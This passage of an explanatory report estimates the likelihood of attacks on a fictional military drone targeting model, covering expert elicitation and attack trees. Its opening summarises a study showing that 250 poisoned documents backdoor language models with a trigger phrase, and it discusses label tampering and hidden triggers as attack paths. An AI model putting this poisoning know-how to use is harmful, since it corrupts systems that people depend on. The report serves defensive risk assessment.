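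The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A share of 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many. The team found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

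The team controlled the training data completely, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't include the work of getting them into a developer's training data. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers give a model before release, though more training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They also note that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and that researchers have studied this much less than planting text on the public web.

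The result doesn't carry over directly to the drone's labels. It concerns language models, and the trigger phrase appeared only in poisoned documents, so no clean document contradicted it. If one labeller leaves launchers unmarked, the model still learns from 39 others who mark the same type of launcher correctly. The National Academies committee's worry about hidden triggers is therefore more relevant here than the number 250. The office should test the attack on a copy of its training data, once with missing labels and once with a trigger.

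### Tests on real weapon systems

Ordinary intrusion has the longest record of realistic tests. In the tests GAO reviewed in 2018, two people got into one weapon system in an hour and took full control in a day. That is less work than the several weeks RAND allows a single professional hacker at its second-lowest level.

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has since reported similar weaknesses. In fiscal 2018, it wrote that tests kept revealing flaws that could stop a mission, although its red teams had trouble getting in or staying in more often than before. In fiscal 2023, the office combined intelligence specialists and several red teams into one opposing force, which again found ways to degrade the missions of major US commands.

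The most recent figures are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Of the 12 systems whose survivability it assessed, six were survivable, two partially so and four not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) were survivable. The rise to 50% may be chance, since the 95% interval for six out of 12 runs from about 21% to 79%. Survivability also covers threats such as jamming and chemical weapons, so the four systems that were not survivable don't imply that hackers would succeed 33% of the time.

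Red teams can do worse than a real opponent. Some programmes put networks or subsystems off-limits to them, and in fiscal 2022 DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that shortages of staff and money limited its ability to imitate state attackers. But red teams also have an advantage, because they don't risk arrest or war. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sent nine teams to test the physical security of military sites, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would let an intruder reach the computer networks. The neighbour would have to risk an agent to learn the same thing about the drone programme's ground station.

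There may be fewer such tests in future. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that DOT&E removed 90 programmes from its oversight list after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Some were cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Cyber testing may be less affected, since Military Times (2026) reports that a new cyber unit filled its posts faster than most of the office.

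None of this measures attacks on the models themselves. DOT&E is still working out how to assess AI systems. DARPA acknowledges on its page about SABER, the project to probe battlefield AI, that nobody has demonstrated poisoning, evasion patterns or model theft in operational settings. It also says that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

SABER is meant to supply the missing measurements. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, it begins with four months of planning, followed by a nine-month exercise against unmanned ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target so that DARPA can see how much difference access makes. This resembles RAND's experiment with five levels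 of knowledge, but SABER uses real vehicles with several sensors.

DARPA is still paying for the work. It gave the arms maker BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Full results are therefore unlikely before 2028, and DARPA may classify the most useful ones.

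### From cost to likelihood

An attacker weighs what it expects to gain from an attack against what it would pay, and then looks at the next best way to get the same result. Formal models of this choice can become elaborate, but a first comparison needs only one line:

net gain = success probability × gain if it works − extra money − chance of exposure × loss if exposed

"Extra" money means the amount above what the attacker would spend on the next best method, so the calculation takes into account RAND's point about cheaper alternatives.

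In the drone example, suppose blinding the drones completely during a war would be worth $100 million to the neighbour. The office keeps its first guesses for success and damage. Bribing a labeller costs $50,000, but there is a 30% chance that someone catches the labeller, which would lose the neighbour agents and surprise worth $20 million. Patterned nets cost $7 million, but the neighbour would otherwise spend $2 million on ordinary ones, so the extra cost is $5 million. The intrusion costs $3 million, with a 40% chance of losing tools and access worth $5 million.

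| Attack path | Expected gain | Extra money | Expected cost of exposure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | $20m | $0.05m | $6m | about $14m |
| Patterned camouflage | $5m | $5m | none | $0 |
| Ground-station intrusion | $8m | $3m | $2m | $3m |

For the labels, the risk of exposure weighs 120 times as much as the bribe, so an office that counted only money would badly underestimate what the attacker stands to lose. The labels still rank first by a wide margin, although the intelligence staff put the chance of an attempt at only 1% a year. The neighbour may not have thought of the attack, or the office may have one of the inputs wrong.

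The most doubtful input is the 40% success probability, which nobody has measured. The engineers could remove one labeller's launcher labels from a copy of the training data, retrain the model and count how many launchers it misses. One labeller in forty handles about 2.5% of the images, so the effect may be small. If the engineers then lowered the success probability to 2%, the expected gain would fall to $1 million and the net gain to about −$5 million. Tampering with the labels would drop from first place to last in the ranking of attacks, unless the test with a hidden trigger showed a higher success probability.

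These figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often any of them will happen. Doubling a net gain of $3 million, for example, doesn't double the number of attempts. A fall in cost matters most when it makes an attack worthwhile or moves it ahead of the alternative. Saving $1 million on patterned nets could change the neighbour's decision, because the nets only just break even. The same saving on the intrusion would matter less, because that attack is already attractive.

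### When AI does part of the attacker's work

AI models can now write working exploits and do much of the technical work of an intrusion. DOT&E wants AI-enhanced tools for its own red teams. How much an attacker saves depends on how much of its cost is work that AI can take over. If that share is s, and AI does the work for a fraction r of the old price, then:

new cost = old cost × (1 − s + s × r)

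If AI can do 80% of the work of the intrusion at a tenth of the price, the cost falls by 72%, from $3 million to $0.84 million, and the net gain rises from $3 million to about $5.2 million. For patterned nets, design might be only 10% of the extra cost, with the rest going on cloth and training crews. The same price cut on design then lowers the cost by only 9%, to $4.55 million. The bribe costs as much as before, because AI doesn't change how much the labeller demands. Cheaper AI therefore favours the intrusion most, even though that is the attack that requires no knowledge of the drone's model.

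When attacks take less labour, one way to set an upper limit on their frequency is to calculate how many the attacker could run with the same workforce. The intelligence staff estimated that the neighbour can run 20 operations a year against 400 similar targets, or 5% per target. If skilled labour is the constraint, and each operation now takes 28% of the labour it used to, the neighbour could run about 71 a year, or 18% per target. That is a ceiling for the average target, because the neighbour may run out of people to read what it steals, or of reasons to attack, long before it reaches 71.

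Cost measurements also go out of date faster than they used to. In 2022, an attacker without the defender's data needed skilled people to collect and label pictures and train a substitute model. An AI agent can now do much of that work. The office should date each cost figure, record which AI tools the red team used, and repeat the test when better tools appear.

### Whether states care about cost

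One objection is that this arithmetic suits criminals but not states. The makers of Stuxnet spent years on a single plant, and RAND's highest level allows up to $1 billion for one operation. A state that fears losing a war won't drop a plan because it costs $5 million and returns $4 million.

The objection is right about money, at least for a state's few highest priorities. But a state can't always buy access when it needs it. According to GAO, US agencies judged in 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, including the group Volt Typhoon, were trying to get into infrastructure networks in advance so they could disrupt them in a major crisis. They would not need to start early if money could get them in on the first day of a war. Poisoning has to start even earlier, before training. Exposure matters to rich states too, since an agent or tool that is discovered may take years to replace.

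The office can check how much the objection matters by deleting the money column and ranking the attacks again. With the measured 2% for the labels, the net gains become $6 million for the intrusion, $5 million for camouflage and −$5 million for the labels. The labels stay last because their main drawback was exposure. Camouflage, which only broke even before, is now close behind the intrusion. If the neighbour doesn't mind the price of the nets, cost barely distinguishes the two attacks, and the agent's report of patterned nets in front of a captured drone camera becomes better evidence than anything in the table.

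## Asking experts for probabilities in a structured way

No test can measure how likely the neighbour's intelligence service is to approach a labeller, so someone has to judge it. Expert elicitation is a formal way of getting experts to state such judgments as probabilities and then combining them. The procedure makes it harder for the most senior person to set the number and leaves a record that others can check, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

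### From a question to a number

The office first has to define an event that somebody can check later. "Will the neighbour target our labellers?" is too vague, because people could disagree afterwards about what counts as targeting. Suppose the ministry and its allies have 1,000 suppliers that handle military data. The office could ask, "At how many of these suppliers will security officers confirm, during the next calendar year, that a foreign intelligence service offered an employee money?" This question specifies the period and who decides. It leaves out undetected approaches, so the office also has to ask what share of approaches security officers miss.

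Asking for a count also lets experts answer with a range, which a yes-or-no question does not. The count should be out of a fairly large total. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes an expert who thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert must also give a lower whole number that the true count has a 5% chance of falling below, the only option is zero, which implies a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A question about ten suppliers would have the same problem.

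The office then chooses its experts. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) report in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that groups of 5 to 12 people typically judge better than individuals and that larger groups add little. Age, experience and reputation among colleagues rarely identify the best judge in advance, so it makes sense to recruit people who know different things, such as a counterintelligence officer, a former manager of a labelling firm and somebody who has recruited agents.

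Next, the facilitator trains the experts by explaining common errors, such as overestimating an event's probability because a recent case comes easily to mind, and giving them practice questions. The questions can be about something unrelated, like the weather, because the aim is to learn how to express uncertainty. Even a short session can help a little, as it did with Friedman's officials.

Each expert then answers alone. Most facilitators ask for three numbers: a low one that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of being above. The low and high numbers form a 90% interval. Another format asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this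 format reduces overconfidence. If an expert answers 10, 60 and 20 with 50% confidence, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 90/50, which gives a 90% interval from 2 to 92.

Suppose three experts' best estimates for the 1,000 suppliers are 1, 10 and 200. When they discuss their answers, they learn that the third expert counted every suspicious message on a networking site, while the first counted only cases that led to an arrest. They agree on a definition and answer again in private, this time with 5, 20 and 40. The estimates are closer because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding, and no expert had to give in to another.

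The choice of average also matters less for the second answers. The first answers have a mean of 70 and a median of 10, so the office could have reported either figure as the panel's view. The second answers have a mean of 22 and a median of 20.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a range that is too narrow. If one expert's 90% interval is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, the average is 45 to 55, which neither expert believes. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives weight to both ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging the ends produces overconfident results. In 18 of 33 studies, a standard statistical test rejected the resulting ranges as inaccurate.

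### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s, and in an early study they asked experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts meet with a facilitator and agree on the probability distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing them all. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", which is roughly the sequence in the supplier example. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, in which analysts score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

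| Method | Contact between experts | How many answers become one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, in writing, over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round | People may drift toward the group without a reason |
| SHELF | A meeting with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution | A dominant person can sway the result |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Usually a plain average | Poor judges count as much as good ones |
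| Classical model | Usually separate interviews | An average weighted by past performance | It needs ten or more suitable calibration questions |

A panel with a colonel and two lieutenants has good reason to keep its final answers private, which favours Delphi or IDEA over SHELF. But Delphi might not have exposed the misunderstanding about suspicious messages unless the experts had written down their reasons. The methods can also be combined. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to experts' IDEA answers about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that the weights can improve the result, but that nobody can be sure beforehand that they will.

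### How Cooke scores an expert

The classical model scores experts on calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in those bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

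Suppose expert A answers ten questions, and the true answers fall into the four bands 3, 2, 3 and 2 times. Half of them are outside A's 90% intervals, when only about one in ten should be. To measure the mismatch, the analyst compares the observed share s in each band with the expected share p, for N questions:

statistic = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

= 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.2 ln 4) ≈ 10.6

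For a well-calibrated expert who answers many questions, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bands. A's calibration score is the chance that such an expert would get a value of 10.6 or more, which is about 0.014. A higher score is better, but the score is not the chance that A is well calibrated.

Ten questions make a crude test. Hanea and Nane show that with so few, the statistic's true distribution is still quite far from chi-square. A perfect score is also impossible, because it would require half an answer in each outer band. The best possible split across the four bands is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83. A split of 1, 6, 2 and 1 scores 0.39, but Hanea and Nane advise against concluding that an expert who scores 0.83 is much better than one who scores 0.39. Cooke also accepts, in *Supplementary Information for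 Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), that ten questions can reveal only large differences.

The test is lenient toward experts who give wide intervals. An expert whose 90% intervals contain all ten answers, with half the answers above the expert's median estimates and half below, scores 0.55 even if the intervals are too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one over the whole range of possible answers. For each band, the analyst multiplies the expert's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the band's share of the range, then adds up the four results. For a percentage, estimates of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2, while estimates of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

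An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Here are the three experts from the supplier example, with invented scores and with their second estimates treated as the means of their distributions:

| Expert | Estimate (suppliers) | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.014 | 1.2 | 0.017 | 2% |
| B | 20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 24% |
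| C | 5 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 74% |

The weighted estimate is about 9 suppliers, compared with 22 for a plain average. Calibration affects the weights most because calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of thousands, whereas information scores typically differ by less than a factor of 3. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for wrong answers with narrow ranges.

Analysts usually set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, A would drop out and the estimate would stay at about 9. Cooke's software can pick the cut-off that gives the combination its best score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

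The weights also rely on differences in calibration that the test can't establish. C gets three times B's weight, mainly because C's calibration score is 0.83 and B's is 0.39. If the office treated the two as equally well calibrated and left A out, the estimate would be 11 instead of 9. That difference is too small to matter here, but the office should run this check whenever one expert gets most of the weight.

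### What performance weights gain

Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts each. In all but one study, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than weighting them equally. This comparison favours performance weights because it was in-sample, meaning that the analysts scored the combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

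For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and scored the combinations on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But their combined score was typically only 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used both to set the weights and to score the combinations.

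The remaining advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges. Out of sample, they had a lower calibration score than equal weights but about twice the information. An office that mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value may therefore prefer equal weights, especially for a risk file in which a wide range does no harm. Performance weights become more attractive if the range is too wide to decide between two tests.

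Other researchers found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands equally often on each side. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives the correct 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, though it doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights would be in an unbiased test of the same studies.

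Cooke's 2022 update covers 58 studies, and in 53 of them performance weights had a better in-sample combined score than equal weights. One of the exceptions was a panel on political violence, where equal weights scored about twice as high (0.46 against 0.23). On another panel, labelled "GeoPol", performance weights scored 0.49 and equal weights 0.11. These two panels are the closest to the drone office's question about intent, and a different weighting scored better on each.

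The case for asking several experts is stronger than the case for weighting their answers in any particular way. In *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Hanea and Nane similarly found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, while only about 7% of combinations of experts, with equal or performance weights, scored that low. An office that relies on one respected specialist is therefore likely to get ranges that miss the true value far more often than they should.

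### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar asked 132 specialists about weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of such weapons, and he wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". His staff chose people they knew, and Lugar telephoned some of them himself to encourage a reply. For each of four kinds of attack, the experts gave a probability for the next five years and for the next ten. The ten-year answers were:

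| Attack | Average | Median | Chance of none, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% | 70.8% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 20% | 67.4% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 15% | 69.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 39.8% | 40% | 60.2% |

Booker and colleagues, who analysed the survey at Johns Hopkins University, counted none of these attacks as having happened by 2024. They call the experts' predictive ability poor, although they say judging the experts was not their aim. They also point out that hardly anyone gave an answer at or near zero.

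The outcome is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. If the four kinds of attack are independent, the averages imply this chance of getting through the ten years without any of them:

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 0.20

The forecasts gave a 20% chance of a decade without attacks, so a quiet decade can't prove them wrong. That chance could have been as high as 60% if the risks rise and fall together, for example because they all depend on the strength of one terrorist movement. A rival forecaster who had given each attack a 5% chance would have put the chance of a quiet decade at 81%. The quiet decade was therefore about four times as likely under the rival's forecasts, which is a reason to lower the original estimates but not to dismiss them.

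Booker and colleagues reach their verdict partly by treating the averages as attack rates and calculating the chance of no attack with a Poisson formula. Some entries in their table don't match the formula. The ten-year chance of no attack should be 0.74 for chemical weapons and 0.67 for dirty bombs, but the table has 0.82 for both. They also extend the five-year averages over fifteen years, find roughly a 50% chance of no attack for each kind, and compare this with flipping a coin. That figure is the forecast probability of what actually happened, and it doesn't mean that the experts were right half the time. In another calculation, offered only as an illustration, Booker and colleagues use the survey as a prior and add the years without a nuclear attack, which lowers the ten-year average only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

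There are better reasons to distrust the survey. Nearly everyone answered nearly every question, though few people can be experts on both nuclear smuggling and germ warfare. The experts gave single numbers without ranges or reasons, so nobody can tell why some answered 0% and others 100%. About 12% of the answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighboring band, which suggests that some people wrote 50% when they meant "I don't know". Answering that way raises the average for a rare event.

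Lugar's questions were also hard to settle. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs loaded with chlorine, and people died, mostly from the explosives. Whether this counted as a "major" chemical attack with "numerous fatalities" depends on definitions that the survey did not give.

People who later used the numbers mostly dropped the caveats. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, and 105 of them used or endorsed its results despite its flaws. Of the 94 that quote particular values, only 14 mention how widely the answers varied. An office that writes "the panel estimates 9 suppliers" in a risk file should expect readers to copy only the 9, so it is safer to include the range in the same sentence.

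### Calibration questions for attacks on military AI

Lugar's experts answered no calibration questions, so nobody could check their judgment before the ten years were up. For calibration, Hanea and Nane prefer predictions to questions about the past, because no expert can already know the answer, and questions from the same field to questions from a neighbouring one. They recommend at least 15 questions for a workshop of a day or more. Hemming and colleagues add that the calibration questions should have the same format as the ones the office cares about, and that at least two people who know the field should review them.

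The drone office could find some good candidates:

| Calibration question | When the answer arrives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 40 passes over patterned nets will the model miss? | After the flights | Success of camouflage |
| How many hours will a red team need to enter the ground station's network? | After the exercise | Success of an intrusion |
| How many of the systems in the Pentagon test office's next annual report will be survivable? | Within a year | Success of attacks in general |
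| How many new incidents will MITRE add to ATLAS in six months? | In six months | Reporting habits as much as attacks |
| How many suppliers will confirm a recruitment attempt next quarter? | In three months | Attempts that somebody notices |
| On how many days next month will satellites photograph patterned nets at the neighbour's training grounds? | In a month | The neighbour's preparations |

Questions based on tests are the easiest to ask and score, because the office controls the test and can produce a new answer whenever it needs one. Questions based on intrusion data are harder to score fairly, because DoD's incident reports have often been incomplete, and a good expert would score poorly because of a gap in the records. Cooke's list of applications includes a 2012 paper on information-security risks, so the method has at least been used in a related field.

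A harder problem is that skill at these questions may not carry over to judging the neighbour's intentions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect good performance on one kind of task to transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts estimated single quantities and how strongly those quantities depended on each other. Experts who did well on the first task tended to do worse on the second.

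An engineer who has watched hundreds of flights may predict miss rates accurately and still know nothing about what a foreign intelligence service wants. If the office weighted the whole panel by test results, that engineer would have the most influence over the question they know least about. Calibration may be partly a general skill, since a person who has learned to give honest ranges for miss rates might also give honest ranges for recruitment attempts. The split tests by Colson and Cooke can't settle this, because they measure how well skill carries over from some calibration questions to others in the same study, and the answers to the study's main questions rarely become known.

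The office can reduce the problem by using two panels. Engineers estimate success, with weights based on test results. Intelligence staff estimate attempts, with calibration questions like the last two in the table. Those questions are about the neighbour's behaviour, and some depend on decisions the neighbour hasn't made yet. If the office can't find enough such questions, equal weights for the intelligence staff are easier to defend than weights based on test results.

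Even good questions about attempts are biased towards those that people can observe. An expert who accurately predicts confirmed recruitment attempts may just know how thorough the security officers are. Nobody knows what share of attempts the officers miss, although a ministry could partly estimate it by making fake offers, much as red teams measure detection with unannounced attacks.

### How close AI forecasters have come

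On many forecasting questions, AI systems can now do about as well as skilled people. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters regularly competes against a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

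Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot. Selection also mattered a great deal for the bots, since a team of all 274 did about 12 points worse than the professionals. That fits the idea behind performance weights, at least on questions that resemble those used for the selection.

In another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July 2026). The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, a bot was in first place on August 20, 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among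 the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places.

The drone office could add an AI system to its panel. Cooke's method allows an "expert" to be a computer program, which would answer the same calibration questions as everyone else. Those questions should be about future events, because a system that can search the web may find the answers to questions about the past. The system would also need access to the secret reports that the human experts have read. Otherwise, its estimates could differ from theirs because it had different evidence, and the office couldn't tell how much of the difference came from judgment.

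A good contest record is still only indirect evidence of how well a forecaster can answer the question about the labellers. The contests cover events whose outcomes become public, often within weeks or months, such as how many cars Tesla delivers in a quarter. On ForecastBench, a new system appears in the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Tampering with labels may come to light years later or not at all. If nobody learns whether a labeller took the neighbour's money, nobody can score the AI system's forecast or the counterintelligence officer's.

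## Combining the evidence when the attacker can react

The drone office now has borrowed rates, intelligence, test results and expert judgments, but none of them covers a whole attack. An attack tree combines them into one likelihood for each attack path. The main dispute is whether this still works when the attacker can see the defences and change plans.

### How Bryant's attack tree works

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999. The root, at the top of the diagram, is the loss the defender fears. The steps that could lead to it branch out below, ending in leaves, which the analyst does not break down further. The attacker needs every branch under an "and" node to work, but only one under an "or" node.

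Bryant gives each leaf a probability and calculates upwards through the tree. He starts with leaves whose probabilities he can get from data or the system's design, such as the insider rate he took from court cases. The drone in his example accepts only encrypted commands and flies home if it stops receiving them, so he assigns zero probability to an attacker switching the link to unencrypted mode. He keeps that step in the tree so that testers still consider it, and he accepts that a small number might be better in case an attacker finds a way around the design. A small number is usually safer, because a zero for one step under an "and" node removes the whole branch from the result.

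Where there are no data, Bryant fits a simple model to expert answers. One of his models covers an attacker who already controls one component of an aircraft and attacks another that is connected to it. It has three factors: the attacker's goal (five options), the robustness of the target component (three) and the maturity of the developer's security engineering (three). Cyber test experts estimated the chance of success for each of the 45 combinations, and Bryant fitted a linear regression to their answers. The resulting formula gives a 30% chance of success for an attacker who wants to write malicious data to a component of average robustness, made by a developer focused on compliance. An earlier version with more factors needed 720 questions, which was impractical.

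Bryant cites research in which formulas built from experts' answers generally outperform the experts themselves. A formula removes the inconsistency of people answering the same question differently at different times, but it keeps any mistake that all the experts share. A linear formula can also produce probabilities below 0% or above 100%, so the analyst should compare its results with the original answers.

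Direct judgment comes last, and Bryant uses it for six leaves. He prefers a 90% interval to a single number, for example 1% to 15% instead of 7%. According to a source he cites, training can teach about 85% of people to give 90% intervals that contain the true value about 90% of the time.

The calculation uses two formulas:

"and" node: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

"or" node: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

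In Bryant's example, an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling a device on the drone's internal network and a 45% chance of then sending a false navigation message. Multiplying them gives a 0.45% chance that both steps succeed, which is correct as long as the 45% is the chance of the second step given that the first has worked. The "or" formula multiplies the chances that each branch fails and subtracts the product from one, which is correct only if the branches are independent.

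If the leaves have intervals, Excel can draw a value for each leaf from its interval, calculate the root, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the interval for the root.

Bryant then calculates each leaf's elasticity, meaning how much the root changes when that leaf changes. In his example, hardening the ground station against attacks over the classified network seems to help most.

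### The drone example in full

Here are the leaves for the drone programme's three paths in a year of war. The numbers are again fictitious, and several come from the earlier examples.

| Path | Step | Central value (90% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Neighbour asks a labeller to alter labels, in any of five years | 5% (1–25%) | Intelligence |
| Labels | The labeller agrees and nobody notices | 20% (7–60%) | Expert panel |
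| Labels | The model learns to ignore launchers | 10% (2–50%) | Retraining tests |
| Camouflage | Neighbour fields patterns designed against a model | 40% (25–64%) | Intelligence |
| Camouflage | The patterns hide vehicles from the model | 10% (3–30%) | Test flights, widened by experts |
| Intrusion | Neighbour tries to break into the station | 30% (12–75%) | Past border conflicts and intelligence |
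| Intrusion | It wants to delete marks, not just watch | 50% (33–75%) | Intelligence |
| Intrusion | It gets in with a stolen password | 12% (5–30%) | Model fitted to a survey |
| Intrusion | It gets in through a software flaw | 15% (6–38%) | Red-team tests |
| Intrusion | It deletes marks before anyone notices | 40% (27–60%) | Expert panel |

Some of these ranges cover a disagreement between sources. The borrowed rate for an attempted break-in was 14% per station and the intelligence estimate was 70%, so the office uses a value between them and a range that includes both. For the labels, suppose the engineers' retraining tests gave 2% when a labeller left launchers unmarked and 50% when the images contained a hidden trigger. The office does not know which method the neighbour would choose.

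The borrowed insider rate serves as a check. It gave a 0.04% chance per year that a labeller works for an opponent, or 0.2% over five years. The probabilities of the first two label steps multiply to 1%, which is five times as high but well within the factor of 50 that the office allowed for that rate.

The two ways into the station meet at an "or" node. Their central values give 1 − 0.88 × 0.85, or 25%. A simulation gives a slightly higher middle value of about 27%, with an interval of 15% to 48%, because each range extends further above its central value than below it. The likelihood of a successful intrusion is then:

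0.30 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6%

The other two paths have only "and" nodes, so the office can combine their ranges with the logarithm rule it used for borrowed rates. The camouflage ranges extend by a factor of 1.6 and a factor of 3 either way:

√((ln 1.6)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 1.2, and e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

The likelihood for camouflage is therefore 4%, with an interval from 4%/3.3 to 4% × 3.3. Multiplying each likelihood by the office's original guess of the capability lost gives the mission loss:

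| Path | Likelihood in a year of war | Capability lost if it succeeds | Mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | 0.1% (0.008–1.3%) | 50% | 0.05% (0.004–0.6%) |
| Patterned camouflage | 4% (1.2–13%) | 25% | 1.0% (0.3–3.3%) |
| Ground-station intrusion | 1.6% (0.5–5.5%) | 80% | 1.3% (0.4–4.4%) |

The office can defend ranking poisoned labels last, because they come out worse than camouflage in only about 4% of simulated cases and worse than the intrusion in about 3%. The intrusion comes out worse than camouflage in about 60% of cases, which is close to even, so the office should treat those two as tied.

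The central values are medians, but the office needs averages for a budget, and a few very bad cases can raise an average. The average losses are about 1.7% for the intrusion, 1.3% for camouflage and 0.16% for the labels, and they rank in the same order as the medians. The average for the labels is three times the median because their range is so wide.

The office can use elasticity to decide what to fix. Halving the chance of getting in through a software flaw reduces the intrusion's likelihood by only about a quarter, because the neighbour can still steal a password. Halving the chance that the neighbour deletes marks unnoticed halves the likelihood, whichever way it got in. Better alarms at the station are therefore worth more than better patching, if each would halve the chance of the step it targets for the same price.

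About 85% of the spread in the camouflage estimate (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale) comes from the test flights, so more flights would narrow the estimate a lot. But if its central value stayed at 10%, the intrusion would be ahead in only about 62% of cases, even if more flights cut their uncertainty factor from 3 to 1.5. The two central values are too close for a better measurement of one to settle the order.

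### What shared errors do

The ranges above assume that errors in the leaves are independent, so that they partly cancel. If one panel makes several of the estimates and is too optimistic about all of them, the errors compound. The intrusion's interval extends by a factor of about 3.4 either way if the errors are independent. If they all go in the same direction, the factor is 2.5 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.5, or about 10, and the mission loss could be from 0.13% to 13%.

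An error that affects every path equally doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the overall probability of a successful attack. If the intelligence staff overestimate how aggressive the neighbour is, they may double all three attempt probabilities. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds is then just under 6% instead of just under 3%. This matters if an office has to justify its whole budget, but not if it only has to rank its tests.

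The events can also depend on each other. If weak network administration both exposes passwords and leaves flaws unpatched, the two routes into the station will tend to work or fail together. In the extreme case, where the password route works only when the flaw also does, the chance of getting in is 15% rather than 25%.

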